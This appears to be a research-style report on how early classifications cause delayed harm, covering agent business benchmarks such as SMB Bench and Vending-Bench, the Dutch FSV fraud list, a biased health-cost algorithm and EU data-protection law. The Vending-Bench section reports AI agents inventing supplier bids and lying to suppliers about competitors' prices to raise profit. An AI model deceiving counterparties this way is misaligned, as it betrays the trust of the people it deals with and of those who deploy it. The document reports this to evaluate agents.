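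Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in judges' leniency in a method called contraction. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because the outcomes of those defendants are known. They then remove the defendants the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compare the two failure rates. This works even if judges relied on information missing from the data, as long as they received similar cases.

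The same idea can show how many customers are lost because of a label. Suppose a queue happens to assign customers at random to two agents, 10,000 each. The first agent labels 2,000 of them "low priority", as before, and 7,200 renew. The second labels only 1,000, with the same mix of right and wrong labels, and 7,350 renew. The first agent applied 1,000 more labels and kept 150 fewer customers, or 15 fewer for every hundred extra labels.

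This comparison depends on three conditions, which Chen and colleagues set out for the general case. The assignment of customers to agents must be unrelated to hidden differences between customers, the agents must label at different rates, and the agents must affect renewals only through the label. The third condition fails if one agent also writes better replies.

The comparison doesn't measure how slow service affects the customers whom both agents label, so estimating the total number of renewals lost because of the label requires another assumption. If slow service affects these customers in the same way, the 2,000 labels lose the company 300 renewals, but it can't check that assumption from its records. Chen and colleagues need a similar assumption to get an exact answer in their setting, and they consider it often implausible.

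Decision-makers may also differ in how they interpret evidence, as well as in how strict they are. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* models judges who differ in this way, which can undermine comparisons based on their average leniency. An agent that applies fewer labels overall may still be harsher towards customers who write short messages.

A company that replaces many human representatives with one model probably loses most of this variation. In return, it may have logs of everything the agent saw when it chose each label. If the agent sometimes labels identical messages differently by chance, the company can compare the customers who sent them. Liu and colleagues show that exact answers are possible when the recorded details account for which outcomes are missing and every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The second requirement fails for any message that the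 agent always labels "low".

### Bounds and expert agreement

When a company can't calculate an exact answer, it can still calculate the range of answers consistent with its data. In the renewal example, the labelled group's renewal rate with normal service could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the company assumes that slow service never makes anyone more likely to renew, the rate must be at least 40%, which means the label lost the company between 0 and 1,200 customers. That range includes the true figure of 300, but it also includes zero, so the company can't rule out that the label did no harm.

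D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* why bounds are widest where a neglected customer most needs them to be narrow. If a model refuses loans that a bank's officers approved, the bank can check those refusals against real repayments, but it has no outcomes for people the model would approve and the officers refused. The width of the bounds is proportional to the number of such cases without outcomes. Similarly, existing records are least useful for judging whether a company should treat its low-priority customers better.

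Wide bounds can still support a decision. Valdrighi and colleagues train a model against the worst case within the range for each unobserved outcome. The resulting model stays within a limited distance of the one that complete data would produce, and the limit shrinks as refusals become rarer or the ranges narrower. In a simulated lending task, their method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible. Liu and colleagues show that one can sometimes rule out an existing algorithm even when outcomes are missing, because another algorithm would be more accurate for each of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

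De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert judgment to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the method treats their shared prediction as the true outcome. They tested it on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Staff learned what happened later only if they investigated. On the real data, the method made little difference to overall accuracy, perhaps because staff were rarely near-unanimous in dismissing a case. In a partly simulated version with many clear dismissals, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the expert judgments corrected this.

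The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead share a misconception. This risk is serious when the experts are copies of one model. The copies may all label customers who send one-line questions "low priority", and the method would then record that guess in the data as the outcome.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), clinicians estimate what would have happened to patients whose recovery went unobserved because of a treatment decision. The researchers evaluate these uncertain cases separately from those with known outcomes. A company could likewise ask experienced account managers to read a sample of low-priority accounts, with the label hidden, and judge which customers would have stayed if they had received normal service. Their answers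 would still be guesses, limited by the few messages a neglected customer had sent.

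## Do agents that run a business act on the delayed effects of their decisions?

Researchers who simulate a business can compare the results of treating the same customer well and badly, which a real company can't do. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a startup over 500 days in a market where decisions have delayed and connected effects. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents SMB Bench, which tests more directly whether agents respond to such effects.

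### A wholesaler whose customers leave quietly

In SMB Bench, an agent spends 90 simulated days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. The business sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning the agent starts with a fresh context and has only its notebook to remind it of earlier days. It searches the company's records, looks at suppliers' offers, places orders and ends the day.

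Several of the agent's decisions have costs that come later. If a shelf runs empty, the records show low sales but not the shoppers who found nothing to buy, so they don't show the full effect of the agent's decision. If the agent delivers less than a restaurant ordered, the company pays 5% compensation at once. In some versions of the simulation, the restaurant also orders less in later weeks. If deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the company loses two-thirds of that customer's orders.

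The agent can prevent short deliveries by turning on "cover", a standing instruction to buy missing goods from a local market at about two and a half times the wholesale price. But cover uses up cash that the agent may need later for ordinary stock.

The final score is the change in the value of the business. It includes a deduction for orders the company stands to lose after day 90, so an agent can't gain by neglecting customers near the end.

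### How paired tasks isolate a delayed effect

Six simulated businesses, each in three versions, make 18 tasks. Customers never react to short deliveries in the normal version, but they do in the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions. In the supplier-shock version, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. For each business, the agent sees the same information on the first morning of all three versions. Sixteen models attempted each task three times, which produced 859 valid runs.

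The normal version is a needed comparison because an agent may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its customers. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, extended cover from 23% to 37% of customers' product lines between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters. It also extended cover in the normal quarters, from 13% to 39%, though orders didn't fall. The increase in the customer-loss quarters therefore doesn't show that it learned from falling orders.

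In both versions of one business, Grok 4.7 concluded that short deliveries did not reduce future orders. This belief was harmless in the normal version, where it was true. In the other version, the customers it had left without cover cut their orders to between 11% and 20% of the usual level, and its notes on the last day still listed the question as unverified.

The benchmark can't show how common such effects are in business, because the researchers chose effects that mattered. They screened 42 candidate tasks and kept only those in which a buyer who ignored the effect lost at least 0.25% of revenue in at least four of the six businesses.

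### Results for 16 models

Bansal and colleagues compared the models with three programs that use no language model. The simplest follows a fixed buying rule based on the last 14 days of sales. The second encodes the practices of experienced wholesalers, and the third has perfect information about the future.

| Buyer | Average profit, all 18 tasks | 6 normal tasks | 12 tasks where customers react |
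|---|---|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 | – | – |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| **Fixed buying rule** | **$6,412** | **$10,051** | **$4,592** |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,427 | $9,764 | $3,259 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
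| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $2,560 | $9,336 | −$827 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $1,501 | $4,597 | −$46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |
| Muse Ember | −$5,383 | $4,108 | −$10,128 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −$5,669 | $4,541 | −$10,774 |
| GLM 5.3 | −$6,454 | $2,250 | −$10,806 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −$7,440 | $480 | −$11,400 |
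| Muse Wonder 1.0 | −$8,291 | $2,701 | −$13,786 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average. The last two columns are more revealing, because several models that buy competently in a normal quarter lose money when customers react. Claude Opus 5.5 earned nearly as much as the fixed rule in normal quarters but did $12,741 worse in the others. (Half of those others also included the failing supplier, so customers don't account for the whole difference.)

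The fixed rule, which never adapts, did $5,459 worse when customers reacted. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had a smaller drop. By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, these three had cover on more than 90% of customers' product lines. The two Gemini models had just as much cover in normal quarters, so their smaller drop seems to come mostly from a cautious habit they adopted early, and less from noticing that customers were leaving.

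A good habit is still useful, and there was some early learning. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2. By day 10 it noticed that those two were ordering as much as before, while the four unprotected customers had roughly halved their orders. It protected those four the same morning.

To check whether models learned later, the researchers measured how much more each one extended cover after day 14 in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones. None of the 15 models with this measure showed a clear increase. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with a difference of 20 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from −4 to 44.

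### Noticing an effect and acting on it

The agents often wrote down what was wrong and then did little about it. Bansal and colleagues examined the notes of nine models in detail and found 136 cases where a model had written a numerical forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of them (79%), the model then stocked less than 60% of the amount it had forecast.

After broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the problem and planned a modest increase. It kept ordering far less than suppliers were offering, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

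To check whether the neglected plans were any good, the researchers took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should restock after a shortage. The models had raised their orders in only eight of these. When the researchers replayed the cases with the planned orders in place, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

In the test of delayed customer loss, the nine models played 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these (21%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 (4%). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it in time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on cover until day 71.

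The other 96% of quarters are not necessarily failures, because an agent that covers everyone from the first morning has no falling orders to explain and so counts as neither noticing nor acting. Agents acted promptly in about one in six of the 69 quarters where they made the connection.

Notes also don't fully show why a model acted. In 91 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol recorded its reason for holding back an order, but the provider's summary of the model's reasoning omitted it, so some agents may have noticed more than the researchers could see.

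Wang and colleagues at Villanova found the same gap between knowing and doing in failed runs, where agents seldom acted on evidence that contradicted an error. SMB Bench adds replays, which confirm that acting would have helped. It also shows a simpler cause of lost profit, since all nine models bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule. Much of the shortfall in profit may therefore come from overly cautious buying in general.

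### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do better. They used four businesses to train it, a fifth to choose settings and a sixth to run a single final test.

Two obvious training methods failed. The first rewarded the model for single restocking decisions, which raised its score on those decisions but lowered profit over 90 days. Products share delivery fees, storage time and cash, so an order for onions that is sensible on its own can be bad for the business as a whole. The second trained a related model to copy 65,235 actions from the most profitable runs. That model crashed in 17 of 24 trials and never beat the run it started from.

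The final training method restores a simulated business from an old run to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the model runs it for the rest of the quarter four times. Each attempt scores 1 if it finishes and earns more than the original run did, and 0 otherwise. An attempt with score R gets the weight (R − m)/m, where m is the average score of the four. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a weight of 3 and the failures get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning.

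This simple score worked better than training on profit in dollars. Under the dollar measure, a crash counted as a loss of about $65,000, so when one of the four attempts crashed, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even if they had done worse than the original run.

On the final test, the trained and untrained models each played 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
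|---|---|---|
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times it switched cover off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training barely changed what the model detected, but it made the model more consistent. Profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. On the fifth business, the untrained model earned more on average across the quarters it completed.

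The untrained model's worst quarter shows how inconsistency can lose money. One customer placed a normal order for onions after a partly short delivery. The model took this as a sign that short deliveries did no harm, and switched off cover 31 times in two days. The company ended the quarter $13,913 down. The model did respond to new evidence, but it abandoned a sound policy because of one weak observation.

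The trained model hadn't discovered that policy itself either. The researchers had worked out from earlier runs that the best buyers cover every customer from the first morning, and they put this in the instructions. The experiment therefore shows that training may help an agent stick to a known rule about delayed effects, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent can find such a rule.

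Following the rule also exposed the trained model's reliance on emergency purchases, on which it spent $11,868 per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending went to goods it could have bought earlier from wholesalers on credit. One likely reason is that its instructions also told it to keep stocks low enough to avoid markdowns. In five of the 12 quarters, it ran short of cash and some of the cover failed. Protecting customers was worthwhile only if the agent also ordered enough ordinary stock days in advance.

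### Vending machines, simulated and real

Vending-Bench, from the startup Andon Labs, is a better-known test of agents in business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

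A final balance shows little about delayed effects because it combines the results of every good and bad decision in one number. It also leaves out costs that would come after the year ends, which SMB Bench is meant to include.

An agent may reach a high balance through conduct that would later hurt the business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while building up a record balance. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an agent lied to a supplier, saying that a competitor had quoted a lower price. A real supplier who found out might raise prices or stop dealing with the company, but the balance reflects this only if the simulated suppliers can do the same.

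Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. In Project Vend, its collaboration with Anthropic, an agent ran a small shop. The agent lost money early on through discounts, according to IntuitionLabs. By August 2025, agents were running seven vending machines with total sales of over $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). They chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people did the physical work.

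The most widely reported mistakes were easy to see. For example, Futurism reported that an agent running a shop in a newspaper's office bought a PlayStation, wine and live fish. Other decisions caused harm that was small or invisible at first and larger later.

| Decision | Cost visible at once | Cost that comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Buying live fish for an office shop | Money spent on unsuitable stock | Little or none |
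| Giving a discount | Less money from that sale | Customers may come to expect discounts |
| Delivering less than a restaurant ordered | 5% compensation | Smaller orders for weeks |
| Letting a shelf run empty | None in the records | Demand looks low, so the next order may be too small |
| Buying emergency stock | A high price | Too little cash for ordinary stock |
| Lying to a supplier | None | Lost trust, if the supplier finds out |

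SMB Bench builds in the later costs of short deliveries, empty shelves and emergency stock, so researchers can measure them. The later costs of discounts and lies are only an expectation. In a real shop, with no paired shop for comparison, an investigator would have to work out whether a customer stopped buying because a discount was withdrawn or for some other reason.

### Support cases with several checkpoints

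Customer support is closer to the "low priority" example than shopkeeping is. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *CirrusBench*, a test made from 1,925 real support cases at a cloud-computing provider. They divided each case into checkpoints where the assistant had to do something important, such as identify the customer's aim, use a tool or offer a solution.

GPT-5, the best of the nine models tested, solved 45.8% of cases with one checkpoint but only 5.3% of those with five or more. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to early errors that build up. This explanation is open to doubt, because success would have fallen even faster if each checkpoint had an independent 45.8% chance of success.

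| Checkpoints in the case | GPT-5's success rate | Rate if checkpoints were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 2.0% or less |

The fall is therefore not evidence that one mistake causes the next, and step-to-step error rates don't settle that question either. But the fall doesn't rule it out, because agents could sometimes skip a checkpoint by solving the problem early, and some long cases may consist entirely of easy steps. Both would raise success on long cases and could hide some compounding of errors.

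The results by type of reply seem more relevant to early labels. The models did best when the right reply was a solution and worst when it was a question to the customer. They tended to propose a fix before they had enough information. Similarly, the agent that chose "low priority" never asked how many people would use the program.

CirrusBench can't show how such haste affects customers over time, including whether they lose patience, come back a month later or leave without saying why. The customer's messages come from the original records, and the researchers used only cases that human staff had resolved. If the agent's reply makes the next recorded message implausible, the test ends.

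### Have stronger models reduced the problem?

On SMB Bench, stronger models clearly do better, and the smallest ones do worst. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon were the only models that clearly beat the fixed rule when customers reacted, but both earned over $3,000 less per quarter than the scripted expert. A run with GPT-6 Astra costs about $213 in computing.

Comparing two versions of one model suggests that general skill can improve faster than the handling of delayed effects. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, profit rose by $2,781 in normal quarters and by $1,381 when customers reacted to short deliveries. The newer model earns more in both cases, but it loses more of its normal profit when short deliveries have lasting effects.

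Vending-Bench scores have not risen steadily. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors but behaved more honestly. Agentpedia gives Opus 4.8's balance as $5,787, slightly above the best result of $5,680 for Claude Fable 5, which is stronger on most long tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that Fable 5 did best at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum setting.

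Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers and did no better than Opus 4.8, so we can't conclude that honesty costs money. The $11,182 record that TechRepublic reports for Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 comes from a version in which agents compete with each other, so it isn't directly comparable with these scores. CirrusBench can't show a trend either, because the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

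The newest results therefore show that agents are getting better at running a business, but give weaker evidence that they are getting better at responding to delayed effects. When customers react, the models that scored best were those that protected them from the start, which works when a company already knows what its customers dislike.

### What simulated customers leave out

The customers in SMB Bench follow rules that the researchers wrote. The pattern of walk-in demand comes from real retail data, but the restaurants' reactions to short deliveries are not based on any company's records. Real restaurants might complain after the first short delivery, forgive it after an apology, or switch suppliers overnight. The benchmark tests whether an agent can respond to one kind of reaction, and the dollar losses depend on how strong the researchers made that reaction.

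The simulation also gives the agent more evidence than many companies get. A neglected restaurant keeps ordering, but less each week, and the agent can compare it with five others that buy similar goods. But the customer marked "low priority" may send one more message and then stop writing. If agents often fail to act on falling orders even after explaining the decline in their notes, they will probably do worse with so little evidence.

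Real customers could make the problem easier in one respect, though, because an agent can ask them what is wrong. Customers of Andon Labs' machines could send requests by chat, so its agents had that option. But the machines were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, whose staff may enjoy testing an agent and are likely to speak up about its mistakes. Their behaviour is a poor guide to how ordinary customers respond to a three-day wait for a reply.

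## What harm have thin early classifications done to people, and what does the law require?

The best-documented cases of lasting harm from an early classification come from government offices and older scoring systems, not from AI agents. In the Netherlands, the tax authority kept a list of fraud suspicions that other officials kept using for years. In the United States, health systems used an algorithm that ranked patients for extra care by expected cost, which gave many sicker patients a lower priority.

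In both cases, an organisation stored a judgment about a person and then relied on it, and investigators later worked out what happened as a result. Neither case can show how often AI agents cause such harm, because human officials made most of the Dutch decisions and the American software produced a score without talking to anyone.

### The Dutch list of fraud suspicions

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud in a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later obtained a copy and interviewed staff who had used it. In its report, *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the regulator counted 542,284 entries, covering at least 244,273 people and about 30,000 entrepreneurs.

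Some entries were based on proven fraud, while others were based on an anonymous tip or a selection rule, which is a test that picks out suspicious tax returns or benefit claims. Until early 2018, staff uploaded in bulk the returns that these rules picked out, and for a time they ticked a box marked "fraud" on all of them by default.

One employee said that about 80% of the people whose returns the team checked could not support the deductions they had claimed. The employee accepted that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud, but said the team had assumed that ticking the box would have no consequences. The box was ticked on about 181,000 entries in the largest category, or 47% of them. Some of these entries recorded proven fraud, so not all of the ticks were mistakes.

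Staff recorded tips even when they didn't believe them. Another employee gave the example of a tip that a neighbour had a big car, and said staff disbelieved such tips nine times out of ten. Suspicions often stayed on the list after an investigation had cleared the person. The departments for individuals and small businesses generally didn't enter the results of their investigations, so an entry looked the same whether they had found fraud, found nothing or never looked.

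FSV also made double counting easy. When an employee added an entry, the software showed how many times that person already appeared, because, according to an internal assessment, one tip counts for nothing while two can justify an investigation. But employees couldn't tell from the number alone whether the entries were independent. Some front-desk staff could see only whether a person was on the list, not why.

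### Who reused the entries

More than 5,000 employees had access to FSV by 2019. The regulator's report describes uses well beyond the checking of individual tax returns.

| User | What the entry was for |
|---|---|
| Staff assessing tax returns and benefit claims | Deciding whether to check a case by hand |
| Debt collectors, until May 2019 | Finding leads for recovering money |
| Benefits staff | Deciding on payment plans and fines |
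| Three models for value-added tax | Counting a person's presence on the list as a sign of risk |
| The risk model for benefits | Supplying some of its initial data in 2013 |

Ministers confirmed the last of these uses in written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA)* (2020). That use matters because a model can preserve a suspicion even if someone later deletes the original entry.

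People on the list could face more questions and closer checks, which could end in a higher tax bill or a refused benefit. In some cases the tax authority automatically refused people a payment plan or a debt settlement because they were on the list, which could mean refusing them over an untested suspicion.

Most people had no way of finding out that they were listed in FSV. The tax authority wrote to them for more information without mentioning it, and according to the regulator, even a formal request to see one's data didn't reveal the entry. Staff had some reason for secrecy, since they wanted to protect informants, but the secrecy also left people unable to dispute what the informants had said.

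### How long it lasted and how it came to light

The oldest entries dated from 2000, because staff had copied them from an earlier system. Ordinary users couldn't delete anything, and senior staff could only hide entries. The tax authority did its first real purge on the day it switched FSV off.

Its own staff had found the problems much earlier. A quick privacy check in April 2018 raised concerns about security, retention and purpose. By January 2019, a fuller assessment had concluded that FSV broke data protection law. In May 2019, managers cut the number of users to about 1,300 by changing the database's internal web address and giving the new one only to selected staff. They never made the planned permanent change to access rights.

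Journalists began asking about FSV in February 2020. The tax authority switched it off on 27 February, and the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the list over the next two days.

In April 2022 the regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million. The fine, set out in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), included €750,000 for inaccurate and outdated data and €1 million for processing data without a legal basis. By then the tax authority had written to about 200,000 people, but had told only about half of them why they were on the list. It said that if it didn't know the reason, it would tell them so.

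These numbers measure the list's reach. It certainly harmed fewer people, since many entries were correct and many others probably had no effect. The regulator could establish what an entry could lead to, but not what each person would have received without one.

### The childcare-benefit scores

The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, also used its risk model to select childcare benefit claims for staff to check. Over several years, the office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee described this treatment in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

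Officials used the score to help decide whom to examine. The debts arose because a very strict reading of the rules then allowed them to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error. A high score would have done far less damage if officials had then phoned people to ask for missing receipts.

In November 2021, the privacy regulator separately fined the minister €2.75 million because the benefits office had for years unlawfully processed applicants' nationalities, including second nationalities. Ministers had already conceded in 2020 that benefits staff had classified people as fraudulent too easily. They said this had caused disproportionate harm to people who might otherwise have got a payment plan.

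### How much of this applies to agents

Much of FSV's design could easily reappear in a company that uses agents. A default value can record more certainty than anyone had, as when the support agent had to choose "low", "medium" or "high". A program may read only the label, just as front-desk staff could see only that a person was listed. If nobody enters the result of a later check, the label stays in place even when the check contradicts it.

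Agents might reuse labels more consistently than officials did. Many officials who could open FSV probably did so rarely, and some may have ignored its entries. An agent that loads the customer's record at the start of every session will read the label every time. But a company can log each time an agent reads or changes a label, while the tax authority kept no record of who had viewed, changed or exported entries.

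The stakes are also higher for taxpayers, who can't move to another tax authority. Refusing a payment plan to someone in debt is much worse than answering a software customer slowly. But taxpayers keep generating evidence, and they can eventually complain to a court or a newspaper. The smaller harm to software customers may be harder to discover, because those who leave stop generating evidence and don't make such complaints.

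### The algorithm that confused cost with need

Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are limited, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data from a large academic hospital. The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

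The software used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Patients in the top 3% by score qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but it failed as a measure of illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Unequal access to care was one reason for the lower spending. Patients who had received less care had cost less, so the software gave them lower priority for more care.

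The researchers found this by comparing the scores with medical records, including diagnoses and laboratory results. Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses and more signs of poorly controlled conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on access by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

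The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, this change cut the bias by 84%. It didn't require replacing the data or inventing a better kind of model, which suggests that most of the harm came from one early choice about what to predict.

The study estimated who missed extra help, but not how missing it affected their health. It may also understate the gap, because patients who seldom see a doctor are likely to have undiagnosed illnesses.

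The software had a year of claims for each patient, so its classification wasn't thin in the sense of resting on one short message, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. The same flaw can still occur in agents. A company might, for example, define a high-priority customer as one who is likely to spend a lot. Checking the label "low priority" against sales would not expose a mistake, because neglecting a customer lowers sales to that customer. The company would need a measure that its own service hasn't affected, such as the number of people the customer employs.

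### Reports about deployed agents

Complaints about automated customer service tend to concern harm that can be serious but that people notice quickly. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026) supported a California bill on access to human staff by citing hours lost in automated systems and delays that affected people's medication, travel and utility accounts.

The same is broadly true of the best-known court case. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that the airline would grant a bereavement discount after the trip. Air Canada's policy ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024 and awarded the passenger about C$812. The chatbot may not have been a language model, and the harm took some time to appear. But the passenger had a screenshot of the wrong answer and a refusal that plainly contradicted it.

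The customer marked "low priority" would have nothing to put before a tribunal. There is no single event to report, because every reply does arrive, but slowly. The customer also never sees the label or the faster service that others get.

People who are refused a loan or a job learn of the refusal, but they usually don't learn that an agent ranked them low at the first step and that everyone afterwards saw only the ranking. The lender may miss the mistake too, because of selective labels. The public didn't know about FSV for more than six years, even though thousands of officials could open it. A shortage of reports of delayed harm from agents, most of which are much newer, would therefore be weak evidence that such harm is rare.

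### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For years it was unclear whether this covered a company that only produced a score and left the decision to somebody else.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the details behind OQ's credit score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

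The court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract, in wording reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. The CJEU's own summary refers to clients giving the score "a determining role" in granting credit. If producing the score did not count as a decision, the lender could point to the score and the agency to the lender, and the person would get an explanation from neither.

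The same reasoning could apply to a chain of agents. If a bank's agent marks an applicant "high risk" and a second agent nearly always refuses such applicants, the law may well treat the first agent's label, rather than the refusal, as the decision.

It is much more doubtful that the ruling covers the "low priority" label. Waiting three days for help with accounting software probably doesn't affect a person as significantly as being refused credit, though waiting for electricity to be restored might. The ruling also concerned a score passed to another company, and a court might treat a label that stays within one company differently. It is also unclear how strongly a later step must rely on a label for the ruling to apply, particularly if an employee occasionally overrides it.

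Under Article 22's exceptions, a company may rely on an automated decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result.

The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would replace a general ban on automated decisions with rules that allow them more easily. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until those talks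 produce a law, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The right to correct a label

Other parts of the GDPR apply even when a label isn't an automated decision. A company must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. People can ask what data it holds about them and where the data came from, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. Under Article 19, the company must then send the correction to everyone it has shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who those recipients are, if asked.

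The FSV decision makes it harder for a company to argue that "low priority" is an opinion and so can't be inaccurate. The Dutch regulator treated a "fraud" tick made without a proper investigation as inaccurate data, and a suspicion that staff had disproved but not removed as outdated data. By analogy, "small account" is inaccurate if the customer employs four hundred people. "Low priority" is harder to dispute because it partly expresses what the company wants, but the customer could still correct the facts behind it.

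The duty to inform recipients helps when a label has spread to other people or organisations, but a company's own agents probably don't count as separate recipients. The general duty of accuracy still covers copies in the agents' notes and summaries, so the company can't lawfully correct one field and knowingly leave the old claim in use elsewhere. The law doesn't solve the technical problem of finding every copy.

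These rights also depend on somebody making a request. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, so people sometimes uncover hidden treatment this way. But drivers deal with Uber constantly and can compare their experiences. A trial customer who gets slow support has little reason to suspect that a label is the cause, let alone send a formal request.

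The GDPR protects people, not companies. In the running example, the customer's contact person has rights over data about themselves, but a label about the customer, a firm with four hundred employees, may not be personal data. The Dutch tax authority similarly left companies out when it began informing people that they were in FSV.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

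| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that the duty to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot would still apply from August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems. This duty has little bearing on delayed failures, since a customer can know they are talking to an AI without knowing anything about the label it has stored.

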